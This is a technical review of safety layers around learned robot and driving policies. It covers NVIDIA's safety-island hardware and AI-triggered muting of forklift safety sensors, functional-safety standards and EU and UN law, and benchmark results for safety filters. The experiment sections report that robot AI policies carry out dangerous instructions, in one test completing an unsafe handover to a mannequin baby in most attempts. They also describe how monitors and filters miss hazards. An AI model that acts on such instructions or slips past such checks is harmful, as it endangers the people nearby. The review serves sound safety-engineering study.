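The computer, IGX Thor, runs large neural networks and safety software on the same chip. NVIDIA separates them with a "safety island", a section of the chip with its own processor, power, clocks and connections. NVIDIA describes the island as capable of SIL 3, a grade under the general functional safety standard IEC 61508 that allows at most one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. The operating system can also run AI software in one virtual machine and safety-critical functions in another. If the AI software crashes, the safety functions should keep running.

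This protects against one type of common-cause failure, in which a fault in the policy's software also disables the safety layer, but not against a human detector that runs correctly and still fails to recognise a person. The platform will run a human detector too, because Agility is using IGX Thor for human detection on Digit 5.

NVIDIA also runs a laboratory that checks whether companies have integrated Halos correctly. Agility is using the laboratory, and Boston Dynamics is a member. After the inspection, a separate agency issues the final certificate. The inspection may save work, but the agency's judgement is more independent because NVIDIA is checking the use of its own products. At the launch, TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting the robotics platform for what an NVIDIA announcement called "certification readiness".

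In an NVIDIA warehouse design, AI perception can temporarily switch off a conventional safety function. Autonomous forklifts that load trailers often crawl or stop inside them because the forklifts' own safety sensors mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles. NVIDIA's design uses fixed cameras to watch the area from outside and mutes the onboard safety system when nobody is there.

The design has four components. The first, an AI pipeline, detects and tracks people and vehicles in the camera images and reports events such as a worker entering the loading area or the forklift crossing a virtual line at the trailer's entrance. The second combines events from several cameras and discards any that arrive too late or don't exceed a confidence threshold. The third, the Safety AI Monitor, checks for conditions that make the perception unreliable, including a blocked camera, a lost connection, steam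 or a failed light. The fourth, the Safety Decision Maker, runs on the safety island and follows fixed rules.

The Safety Decision Maker mutes the forklift's onboard safety system when the forklift is inside the trailer and the loading area is empty, so the forklift can work at full speed. It reactivates the onboard system when a worker enters the area or the monitor reports a problem. TÜV Rheinland has inspected this as a safety concept, a stage that comes before certifying a working installation.

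Muting is an established practice in factories. For example, a light curtain may let a pallet pass on a conveyor but still stop the machine for a person, using simple sensors that recognise the pallet's size and timing. In NVIDIA's design, a neural network supplies the condition for muting, so a learned component can loosen a conventional limit. If the model could only tighten limits, the onboard system would stay active regardless of the camera data. The fixed rules on NVIDIA's safety island instead act on whatever the perception system outputs.

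Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cameras miss one entering worker in 10,000 and the forklift's own sensors miss one in 100,000. If both systems are active and independent, both miss the same worker once in a billion entries. When the forklift's sensors are muted, the miss rate rises to the cameras' one in 10,000, which is ten times worse than the forklift's sensors alone. The true figures could be much better, and a worker will not enter every time the sensors are muted. But the cameras are the only channel during muting, so their miss rate has to be low enough by itself.

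The Safety AI Monitor helps with part of this because it can detect that the lights have gone out or that the scene no longer resembles the training data. But a worker in an unusual posture, half hidden behind a pallet in good light, may not trigger a warning, because the image as a whole looks normal. If the confidence threshold applied to a faint detection of a person, the system might also discard the one event that should restore the forklift's sensors. A cautious developer would require high confidence to declare the area empty but very little to declare it occupied. NVIDIA lets developers customise this logic, so the safety of an installation depends partly on their choices.

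Someone already inside the trailer is harder to protect. NVIDIA describes cameras covering the loading area and a virtual line at the trailer's entrance, but doesn't mention a view of the interior. If a worker walked in before the system started, or the tracker lost them at the entrance, the loading area could look empty while they stood in front of the forklift.

The perception system that NVIDIA trusts here has a narrow task. Developers can film thousands of people entering a loading area, count how many the system misses, and repeat the test after every update. They can't test a VLA this way across all possible household instructions. A company could therefore reasonably let a person detector mute a forklift's sensors and still refuse to let a language backbone raise a robot's force limit.

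## What standards and law require whatever the model

A company could trust its model completely and still have to show a customer, an insurer or an approval authority that its car or robot is safe. If existing rules require a separate safety layer, the layer is little evidence of what the company's engineers think of the model. The rules explain the use of force limits, emergency stops and duplicated hardware well, but they explain less well why a company would add a validator that judges how a learned model drives.

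### Voluntary standards and binding law

ISO standards are not compulsory in themselves, but companies often have little choice about following them. Most contracts with suppliers of car electronics require ISO 26262, according to the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, so a supplier that ignores the standard would usually breach its contract. ZVEI also describes full compliance as the usual minimum for the "state of the art" in functional safety, but not as enough to make a product safe.

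Under EU law, once the European Commission has listed a "harmonised" standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may choose not to follow the standard, but must then prove conformity without that presumption.

| Document | Subject | Legal force | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
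| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions in road vehicles | Voluntary, but common in contracts | 2018 edition, due for revision |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards in road vehicles without a malfunction | Voluntary | 2022 edition |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Voluntary | Published in 2024 |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Voluntary | In use since 2020 |
| UN Regulation 185 | Approval of automated driving systems | Binding in countries that apply it, once adopted | Open to objections until the end of January 2027 |
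| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | Voluntary | 2025 edition |
| ISO 25785-1 | Self-balancing industrial robots | Voluntary | Committee draft |
| ISO 13482 | Robots around the public | Voluntary | 2014 edition, under revision |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Functional safety and AI | Guidance only | Published in 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Functional safety and AI | Voluntary | Draft |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines sold in the EU, including robots | Binding | Applies from 20 January 2027 |

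### What the car standards require

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a car's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. It expressly excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken (ISO, 2018). Its safety grade, the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), depends on severity and exposure, as grades for machinery do, but also on whether the driver could still control the vehicle. A robotaxi has no driver to correct a fault, so the same fault can need a higher ASIL at Level 4 than at Level 2, whatever model the car uses.

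ISO 26262 does little to address cases where a neural network misreads a scene even though the hardware and code work as designed. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) found that the standard was not designed to accommodate machine learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) still describes conventional functional safety standards as failing to address the distinctive features of machine-learning software.

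ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", deals with that gap. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) calls it essential for autonomous driving because it covers failures of perception and decision-making. Engineers look for conditions that trigger such failures, such as low sun behind a pedestrian, and then improve the function, restrict where the car may drive, or add a measure that limits the harm. They also have to search for dangerous situations they did not anticipate. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* gives the example that the perception system must rarely fail to detect a pedestrian in the car's path.

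ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for the AI itself. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It requires developers to derive safety requirements for the AI component, show that the training and test data suit those requirements, and monitor the component in use. The ISO draft includes an example architecture and a clause on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems. According to *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), the specification also addresses the unpredictable behavior of learned components on unfamiliar inputs.

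UL 4600, from the American standards body UL, requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard lists many subjects that the argument must cover, including machine learning, and calls for independent assessment. It does not prescribe a design or set a pass mark for a road test.

None of these four documents requires a company to put a validator behind an end-to-end model. But the company needs evidence of safety, which is much easier to produce for a simple validator than for a large network.

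### Splitting a requirement between two elements

ISO 26262 lets engineers divide one strict requirement between two elements, a technique called ASIL decomposition. *Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition* (Favaro and Piovesan, 2011) gives the example of an electric motor in a car. Software on the main processor reads several sensors and switches the motor on. The safety goal, rated ASIL D in the hazard analysis, is to avoid switching it on by mistake. Each sensor could cause the mistake by itself, so the sensors and the software all inherit ASIL D.

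The hazard analysis in the example also shows that an unwanted start is dangerous only above a certain speed. The engineers therefore add a small circuit that reads the car's speed and disables the motor's driver circuit above that threshold. The added circuit has its own clock and power supply, runs no operating system, and costs about a tenth as much as a full microprocessor. It takes over the ASIL D requirement, so the main software drops to "QM" (quality management), which means ordinary good development practice without a safety grade.

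Favaro and Piovesan give the permitted ways to divide an ASIL D requirement. The table applies them to a driving network and its checker.

| Network's grade | Checker's grade | What the developers must show |
|---|---|---|
| QM | D | The checker meets the full requirement; the network needs no safety grade |
| A | C | A demanding case for the checker and a light one for the network |
| B | B | A moderate case for both |
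| C | A | Most of the burden stays with the network |

The top row is attractive to a company whose network has several billion parameters, because nobody has to certify the network. The company can also replace the backbone without reopening the certified part of the argument, as long as the checker still works. These are good commercial reasons to choose this row, even for engineers who fully trust the model.

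*Taming Silent Failures* proposes pairing an AI component in an ASIL D function with a simpler monitor verified to, for example, ASIL B, and a verified way of reaching a safe state. Under the splits above, however, if the monitor is at ASIL B, the AI component must also meet ASIL B. If developers cannot show that the component meets any ASIL, the monitor must meet ASIL D.

The two elements must also be independent. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that both keep the original grade if they are not. A validator that shares an encoder with the policy would probably fail this condition, putting the network back at ASIL D. Independence is also difficult to achieve when the two run as separate programs on one processor, because they share memory and an operating system. Favaro and Piovesan found that achieving it this way often costs more than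 adding hardware. Even after the requirement is split, the ASIL D limits on random hardware failures still apply. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) describes earlier work that goes further and checks the subsystems' independence and diversity while the car is running.

Each element has to achieve the safety goal without the other's help, which limits the goals engineers can usefully split. If the goal is to avoid a sudden full turn of the steering wheel at motorway speed, a checker needs only the car's speed and the requested steering angle, so it can be small and certifiable while the network stays at QM. If the goal is to avoid hitting pedestrians, the checker has to find them itself, so it needs perception nearly as good as the network's and is nearly as hard to certify. Decomposition therefore suits layers that check speed, torque and steering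 better than layers that make driving judgements, as Waymo's validator does.

### What the robot standards require

ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218 in 2025, one for industrial robots and one for the installations around them. The 2011 edition set a single default for safety functions, performance level d with a two-channel structure, whereas the 2025 edition sets requirements for each function. It also incorporates the collaborative-robot guidance of ISO/TS 15066, the source of the force limits in the previous section. Work on a separate standard for the contact thresholds began in June 2025, according to *ISO/AWI 15066-1*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN.

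The draft ISO 25785-1 covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. ISO limits it to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it does not cover home robots such as 1X's NEO. The draft also excludes inherently dangerous loads, such as molten metal or acid. A planned second part will cover installing these robots for particular jobs.

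*How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* describes the drafting from the perspective of Novanta, a supplier that takes part in it. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication around mid-2028. The drafting group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers decide how to achieve them. Agility plans to sell Digit 5 before then, so it has to design the robot's safety functions without a finished standard for such robots, though it can draw on the general machinery standards and the draft.

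ISO 13482 is the main standard for robots around the public. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, and the revision extends it to service robots in general. These robots meet children, visitors and other people with no safety training, and they can't be fenced off. A separate ISO working draft collects the safety requirements that industrial and service robots share.

### AI inside or beside a safety function

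The technical report TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, 2024) distinguishes three uses of AI. AI can carry out a safety function, as the person detector on Digit 5 does. A safety function without AI can protect people from equipment that AI controls, as when a hard-wired speed cap limits a VLA. Engineers can also use AI as a tool to develop a safety function. The report also classifies AI technology by how far existing functional safety standards can cover it. The most difficult class contains technology for which no known set of methods gives enough assurance.

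TR 5469 is guidance, so nobody can certify a product against it. Its planned successor, TS 22440, is to contain requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and worked examples in Part 3. DIN lists the same three uses for Part 1, which is meant to be read with the ordinary functional safety standards. According to ISO/IEC, the comment period on Part 3 closed in April 2026.

The use of a conventional layer to guard a learned policy is about to have its own place in a standard. *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body BSI, describes it as "conventional technology" ensuring the safety of a system that uses AI. A developer who follows TS 22440 may still put AI inside the safety function, but will have to provide more justification.

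### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and covers robots sold in the EU. Manufacturers can assess the conformity of most machines themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that always need an outside assessor. Two involve machine learning: safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use it to ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in.

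Interpretations differ on whether "self-evolving" includes a network whose weights no longer change after training. Intertek (2025), a testing company that would gain business from a broad reading, argues that it does, because the network evolved during training and its behavior in operation reflects that. The broad reading would require outside assessment of most learned safety components, while a narrow one would require it only for those that keep learning after sale.

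On both readings, the duty applies only if the safety function uses machine learning. A VLA that folds laundry behind a conventional force limiter does not trigger it merely by being a VLA. If the manufacturer removed the limiter and relied on the VLA to avoid hurting people, the VLA would be ensuring a safety function, and on the broad reading an outside body would have to assess it. A conventional safety layer can therefore save a manufacturer an expensive assessment, even if the manufacturer trusts the VLA.

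CEMA, the European farm machinery association, explains in *The new Machinery Regulation is published* that the risk assessment for a self-evolving machine must also consider how the machine will behave after sale, including where it will move and what tasks it will do. Safety software that makes decisions must record data on each one. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) adds that people must remain able to intervene.

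In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* took machinery out of the directly applicable high-risk requirements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers may use standards developed for the AI Act to gain the presumption of conformity.

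From January 2027 until those additions apply, a learned safety component will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's existing health and safety requirements but not the AI-specific ones. EUROGIP, a French body on occupational risks, stresses in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the existing requirements still apply in full. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the period a "two-year limbo" and objects that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee.

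The July regulation also redefined "safety component" for the AI Act. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A laundry-folding policy does not have that purpose, but if it failed, the robot's arm could hit someone. An independent limiter on the arm strengthens the manufacturer's argument that a policy failure would endanger nobody.

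### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for self-driving cars. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists manufacturers' main duties. They must have an audited safety management system for the whole life of the driving system. They must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and performs at least as well as a competent human driver. They must also record safety data, and monitor and report on the system's performance on the road.

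The type-approval regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to enter into force in roughly a month. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026, and it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. A parallel global technical regulation binds car makers only where a country writes it into domestic law, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains.

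Autonomous Vehicle International describes the new requirements as "outcome-focused". A manufacturer could try to meet them with a single end-to-end model if it had enough evidence. That evidence would be hard to collect, which is one reason Mobileye's researchers preferred to test independent subsystems separately.

### How well certification explains the layers

Many machines with hand-written controllers also have safety layers, as would be expected if certification were the reason for them. The motor example from 2011 has a separate limiter around ordinary software. ISO/TS 15066 dates from February 2016, seven years before RT-2. Honda sold a car with automatic emergency braking in 2003, and EU law has required the function in all new cars since July 2024. A Mercedes-Benz CLA sold in Europe would therefore need emergency braking even if it had no end-to-end model.

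The safety layers should also grow with legal and commercial exposure. Digit's grew once it worked on customers' sites, and NVIDIA's hardware grows between Level 2 and Level 4. A new backbone didn't prompt the change in either case.

Certification explains Waymo's validator less well. Most of Waymo's driving is in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and no federal vehicle standard requires a second system to check a driving model's trajectories. Fear of liability could still lead a company to add one, because after a crash it would want to show that it had not relied on one network. But Waymo's validator is partly learned, which makes it harder to certify, and a company worried only about certification would have avoided that. It seems more likely that Waymo wanted a second judgement of the trajectories.

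Agility's person detector raises a similar difficulty, because a simple laser scanner would be much easier to certify under European law.

### Doubt written into the standards

Standards often come partly from the engineering teams that follow them, although the certification explanation assumes they come from outside. NVIDIA says that it helps to "influence, co-create, and follow" standards, and it lists seats on the groups responsible for ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, TR 5469 and TS 22440. It also contributed to IEEE 2846, which covers the assumptions about other road users used in safety models for automated driving. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, led that work after Mobileye had published its own rules for safe distances.

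Some of that advice reflects doubt about learned components. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues write in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* that AI is widely accepted to be "disruptive for safety engineering methods and practices". One of those colleagues, Philip Koopman, led the drafting of UL 4600. EU lawmakers cited "unpredictable model behaviour" as one of the risks that justify special requirements for AI. If engineers wrote their doubts into a standard ten years ago, a company that complies with it today may be acting on those doubts even if nobody on its current team shares them.

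This objection weakens the contrast between complying with a rule and doubting the model, but it applies to some rules more than others. ISO 26262's rules for splitting requirements come from older practice with ordinary electronics, and the force limits come from measurements on people, so neither reflects an opinion about neural networks. TR 5469's distinction between AI and non-AI safety functions probably does reflect an opinion, though about AI technology in general.

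Very little in these documents concerns pretraining. One exception is in the July 2026 regulation, where a list of codes separates systems built on general-purpose AI models from other machine learning. The codes show which kinds of AI an assessment body is competent to examine. They do not cover machinery or set stricter limits for products with a pretrained backbone.

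## Experiments on safety layers and inherited behaviour

Experiments can test what a robot model inherits from its pretraining. Researchers can also run the same policy with and without a safety layer and count the collisions, figures that companies rarely publish. Most of these studies use one robot arm at a table, usually in simulation. They show that filters prevent many collisions but can leave tasks unfinished, and that a robot may carry out instructions that a vision-language model can recognise as dangerous.

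### A filter added to a finished policy

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes AEGIS, a safety filter that engineers can attach to a VLA without retraining the model. It uses a control barrier function to keep the robot's hand away from an obstacle.

To locate the obstacle for the filter, AEGIS first gives a vision-language model the instruction and a camera image, and the model names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton. An object detector then draws a box around that object in the image, and two depth cameras convert the contents of the box into points in space. The software discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, which are probably errors, and keeps the largest cluster of the rest. It fits one ellipsoid around the cluster and another around the robot's hand, and the filter keeps the two apart. The filtering step takes about 0.36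 milliseconds, roughly a fiftieth of the time the policy needs.

AEGIS still relies on a pretrained model. Its proof that the hand will never hit the obstacle holds only if the vision-language model has named the right object and the ellipsoid covers all of it.

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. They adapted LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks, by placing household objects next to the target or in the arm's path. Their benchmark, SafeLIBERO, has 16 tasks with two layouts each and 50 attempts per layout, for a total of 1,600 attempts.

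| | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts without a collision | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Tasks completed | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Tasks completed, two-step tasks only | 54.3% | 46.3% |

On average, the filter improved task success as well as safety, because the unfiltered policy often knocked over an obstacle that then blocked its view of the target. But success fell on tasks that required placing two objects in sequence. Hu and colleagues observe that the filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training data, such as unusually high above the table, where the policy may behave erratically and never return to the task.

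The arm still hit something in 31% of attempts. Hu and colleagues blame perception for most of these collisions, for example when the system picked the wrong obstacle or removed too many of an obstacle's points. The filter also protects only the hand, so the elbow can hit things. Hu and colleagues also tried AEGIS on a real arm, but they show the results in a video and give no success rates in the paper.

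### How precisely a filter must know where things are

A simulator can give a safety filter perfect information, including exact positions, which no real robot has. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026), a study by an independent researcher, measures how much a filter gains from this information and how quickly the gain disappears when the positions are slightly wrong.

In this design, the policy proposes an action chunk and the filter runs it in an exact copy of the simulation. An attempt counts as unsafe if, for example, the robot pushes an object it should have left alone by more than 5 millimetres or presses with more than 200 newtons. If the chunk would break a limit, the filter simulates 15 alternatives from the same policy and picks the one with the fewest violations. If they are all unsafe, it also tries lifting the arm.

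When the filter had perfect information, the share of safe attempts by π0.5 on LIBERO's longer tasks rose from 70.5% to 94.0%, while task success fell from 88% to 83%. Bolla then added random errors to the object positions given to the filter. A median error of about 3 millimetres removed 70% of the safety gain on one set of tasks and 34% on another. Part of the loss came from the filter's own check. A shifted object could appear to have already moved past the 5-millimetre limit, and the filter then could not flag a new violation.

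Realistic position errors reduced the safety gain more than random errors with nearly the same median. The realistic errors came from a network that estimated positions from camera images. Its median error was only 0.56 millimetres for objects the robot should not touch, but one estimate in ten was off by more than 3.4 millimetres. Engineers therefore can't tell how well a filter will work with a perception system from the system's typical error alone. A filter that only keeps the robot away from objects should tolerate such errors better than Bolla's, because engineers can add a margin, whereas Bolla's filter has to predict small pushes and contact forces.

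Bolla also trained neural networks to replace the simulator. They detected dangerous situations fairly well, but a network that was not given the proposed action did just as well as those that were. When ranking 16 possible actions in the same situation, the networks scored 0.55 to 0.56, where guessing would score 0.5. They had mostly learned which situations are dangerous and very little about which action would be safe. Only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions included both safe and unsafe options, so better data might help. For learned validators in general, including those in cars, a high score for detecting danger does not show that the validator can choose the safer of two trajectories.

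In over 40% of the cases where π0.5's own choice was unsafe, none of 64 alternatives from the policy was safe either. A layer that only chooses among the policy's proposals would fail in those cases. Lifting the arm whenever the policy's choice looked unsafe, without ranking any alternatives, achieved most of the full filter's gain. This supports the Simplex approach, although the experiment still relied on the perfect simulator to decide when to use the fallback.

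Bolla's filter is too slow for a robot to use as it stands, because it took 5 to 8 seconds to handle an unsafe proposal and the robot needs a new decision every quarter of a second. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) also finds that filters do better when they are given true obstacle positions than when they infer them from images. Its image-based filters still had high collision rates on a grabbing task and a wiping task. Results that rely on a simulator's known positions are best read as an upper limit on the same filter's performance on a real robot.

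### Training safety into the policy

Instead of adding a filter, developers can train the policy to avoid danger by itself. SafeVLA, a method from 2025, does this with reinforcement learning. The robot earns a reward for completing its task and incurs a cost for unsafe behaviour, and training looks for the policy that will

maximise the expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d,

where d is a safety budget. In practice the algorithm maximises reward − λ × cost and adjusts the weight λ as it goes. While the average cost exceeds d, λ rises and unsafe behaviour becomes more expensive; once the cost is below d, λ falls again.

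SafeVLA's limit applies to the average over many attempts. If the limit is one collision in ten attempts, a policy that collides in every tenth attempt meets it. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) criticises SafeVLA for this reason. A filter instead checks every action.

At least two studies have compared a filter with SafeVLA on the same tasks. In *SafeDojo* (2026), researchers from Peking University and other institutions first trained a different VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, on collision-free demonstrations. They then either added AEGIS, trained the policy further with SafeVLA, or trained it with their own new method, in which the policy practises in a learned video simulation. The table covers 800 attempts per method on the SafeLIBERO layouts where the obstacle is near the target. The first column shows averages across the 16 tasks.

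| | No collision | Task completed | Task completed with no collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 63.9% | 52.1% | 39.0% |
| With AEGIS | 81.5% | 32.4% | 28.5% |
| With SafeVLA training | 71.3% | 54.3% | 45.0% |
| With SafeDojo training | 72.8% | 64.5% | 53.3% |

The filter prevented the most collisions, but the robot completed the fewest tasks with it. In one task, the robot had to put a mug on a plate and a chocolate pudding beside it. With AEGIS, it avoided the obstacle in every trial but never completed the task. A robot can avoid collisions by standing still, so the last column is the fairest measure of usefulness.

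Hu and colleagues found that AEGIS improved average task success, but in *SafeDojo* it lowered success by almost 20 percentage points. The starting policies probably explain part of the difference. Hu and colleagues used π0.5, which collided in 83% of attempts, so the filter could prevent many collisions that would have ruined the task. The policy in *SafeDojo* had already learned from collision-free demonstrations and collided in only 36%. The filter could prevent fewer collisions there, but it could still move the robot into positions unfamiliar to the policy.

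AEGIS looked somewhat better on a real robot arm, where each method had 50 attempts across five tasks. The policy alone completed the task in ten attempts, five of them without touching the obstacle. With AEGIS, it completed nine, eight of them without contact. SafeVLA training led to 18 completions without contact, and SafeDojo training led to 35. These numbers are small, and the only obstacle in each task was a box in the robot's path.

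Tayal and Nambi compared another filter, VisionCBF, with SafeVLA in five simulated environments, with 200 attempts in each. VisionCBF had the lower safety cost in all five but the lower success rate in four, counting as successes only attempts that reached the goal without a violation. In a household navigation task, for instance, VisionCBF succeeded in 24% of attempts and SafeVLA in 59%.

Both studies found that the filter was better at preventing harm but usually worse at completing tasks. Both teams were promoting new training methods, which performed best overall, so they had little incentive to tune the filter well. A filter's developers might get better results from it on the same tasks.

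Safety learned in training can weaken when the scene looks different. When Tayal and Nambi changed the colours or lighting in a robot navigation task, SafeVLA's safety cost rose by more than half. The changes affected their own method less. They didn't test the filter this way. In a dim room, depth cameras would probably still measure distances correctly, but the vision-language model in a filter like AEGIS might identify the wrong obstacle.

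The main comparisons leave out a filter around a policy that has already had SafeVLA-style training, which is the combination a company would be most likely to sell. Such a policy would propose fewer dangerous actions, so the filter would intervene less often. *SafeDojo* recommends adding runtime monitoring and human oversight to its trained policies.

### Rule-based planning for cars

Driving researchers test planners in two ways. In an open-loop test, the planner proposes a path from a recording of a drive, and the researchers compare it with the path the human driver took. Waymo tested EMMA on nuScenes this way. In a closed-loop test, a simulated car follows the planner's path, so the planner's mistakes affect what happens next.

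The best planner in open-loop tests may not be the best in closed-loop tests. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark, reports that learned planners did best in open loop, but the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple rule for adjusting speed to the vehicle ahead, scored highest in closed loop. A small error can take a learned planner into a situation missing from its training data, where it makes a larger error. The arm in Hu and colleagues' experiments had a similar problem after the filter moved it somewhere unfamiliar.

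The winner of the 2023 nuPlan challenge, PDM-Hybrid, also relied mainly on rules. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) describes it as the Intelligent Driver Model extended with a learned forecast of the car's own path. According to *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024), the learned part corrects only the more distant points of the trajectory, so it has little effect on what the car does next. The learned and rule-based parts have nearly opposite roles in the Mercedes-Benz CLA.

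nuPlan may have favoured the rules. The other cars in the simulation followed a similar driving rule, so the Intelligent Driver Model's assumptions about them were unusually accurate. PDM-Hybrid also never changed lanes, because the rule-based planner often collided when it was between two lanes. A fallback stack with this weakness could keep its distance and brake but might get stuck behind a parked lorry.

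Learned planners have improved a great deal since 2023, so the nuPlan challenge results are now mainly of historical interest. The learned planners on nuPlan imitated recorded driving and had no language backbone, so their failures support doubts about learned components in general, but not about internet pretraining specifically. The challenge also did not test a validator. To test one, researchers would have to run the same end-to-end planner in closed loop with and without rule-based checks, then count the crashes the checks prevented and the times they caused unnecessary braking.

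### Tests of semantic hazards

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether models understand dangers such as putting a soft toy on a hot stove. Collision counts don't measure this understanding. In one example, a recycling robot stands next to a curious child and is told to ignore the child and crush the rubbish with its gripper. The model must answer whether the instruction is undesirable.

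For some questions, the researchers started with ordinary images filmed by robots and people. One model suggested a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator made it. Other questions are based on hospital injury reports. People labelled some of the instructions as desirable or undesirable, and the score measures how often the model being tested agrees with those labels.

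Sermanet and colleagues raised the score by adding a "constitution", a list of behavioural rules in plain language, to the model's prompt. The best constitution reached 84.3%. Automatically revising another set of rules raised the score from 68.7% to 80.6%. They also demonstrated a robot rejecting actions that broke its constitution, but the benchmark only scores answers about scenes and instructions, so it doesn't measure whether a VLA that answers correctly would also refrain from the unsafe action.

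HazardArena tests physical actions, both in simulation and on a real robot arm. For the real-arm test, Chen and colleagues trained a VLA called π0 only on harmless tasks, then ran it 100 times on each of five dangerous instructions, using harmless stand-ins for anything that could hurt someone. The robot completed the dangerous task in 198 of the 500 attempts (39.6%), compared with 46% for harmless tasks. It carried out the unsafe version of a handover to a baby, represented by a soft mannequin, in 82 of 100 attempts.

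A robot that fails at a dangerous task because it is clumsy can look cautious if researchers count only completed tasks. Chen and colleagues therefore also counted how often a robot reached the point where harm was imminent, even if it then dropped the object. In simulation, π0 completed 33% of the dangerous tasks but reached that point in 61%.

One of the two remedies tested was to add an equal number of demonstrations in which the robot starts to respond to a dangerous instruction, then withdraws its arm. On the real arm, dangerous completions fell from 198 to two, with no loss of success on harmless tasks. In simulation, most of the remaining failures were in pairs whose safe and unsafe versions looked very similar. The refusal demonstrations came from the same scenario templates as the test tasks, so it is less certain that the robot would refuse an instruction involving an unfamiliar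 kind of danger.

The other remedy was a semantic safety layer, in which a separate vision-language model looked at the scene and the instruction and could replace the policy's action with a command to hold still. Such a layer misses hazards that its model doesn't recognise. In the test, it caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but none of the hazards to property, such as throwing away something valuable. It also raised a false alarm in a third of the harmless cases in the fire category.

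### What survives robot training

Chen and colleagues suggest that action training may suppress or bypass a backbone's ability to recognise danger. Their evidence is indirect, because the model that recognised the fire hazards was an external judge. Its score doesn't show whether the robot policies' own backbones could recognise them. The policies may have lost that ability, kept it without using it, or never had it.

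Several papers on VLA training report that the backbone loses some of its general knowledge. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) finds that learning to produce actions often weakens a model's reasoning and its understanding of images. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports a "significant loss of pre-trained knowledge" with the simplest training method for models that output continuous movements. *ChatVLA-2* (2025) describes a model designed to keep such knowledge, but reports that many abilities still disappear.

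*LangForce* (2026) cites earlier work that gives two causes. Robot training can overwrite the links between images and text, and the task of controlling a robot can compete with that of understanding a scene. Robot data are also much less varied than internet data. *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026) argues that this weakens the backbone's ability to connect words with the right objects, which a VLA needs to handle new situations.

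Developers have tried several ways to prevent the loss:

- They can freeze the backbone and train only the part that produces actions. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) points out that the backbone then cannot fully adapt to controlling a robot.
- *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* stops the training signal from the action component before it reaches the backbone, which still learns from a simpler version of the actions. The resulting models follow instructions better but still sometimes ignore them.
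- Hancock and colleagues describe movements in ordinary language, so that the robot data look more like the backbone's pretraining text, and change only a small set of added weights. EMMA's developers wrote trajectories as plain text for a similar reason.
- *Bring Back Language to Actions* merges the parameters of a finished VLA with those of a vision-language model, without any further training.

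How much of the backbone's knowledge a VLA keeps therefore depends heavily on the training method, and two VLAs with the same backbone may inherit quite different things from it. A company that changes its training method may need to repeat its safety tests even if the backbone stays the same.

These papers mainly examine general abilities such as reasoning, image understanding and instruction following. Measurements of refusals before and after action training are much harder to find. A direct test would give a backbone a set of dangerous instructions, train it on robot data, and then repeat the instructions, recording what the model writes and what the robot does. Chen and colleagues compared early and late stages of robot training, but the early policies could hardly complete any task, so their low rate of completing dangerous tasks is not evidence of refusal.

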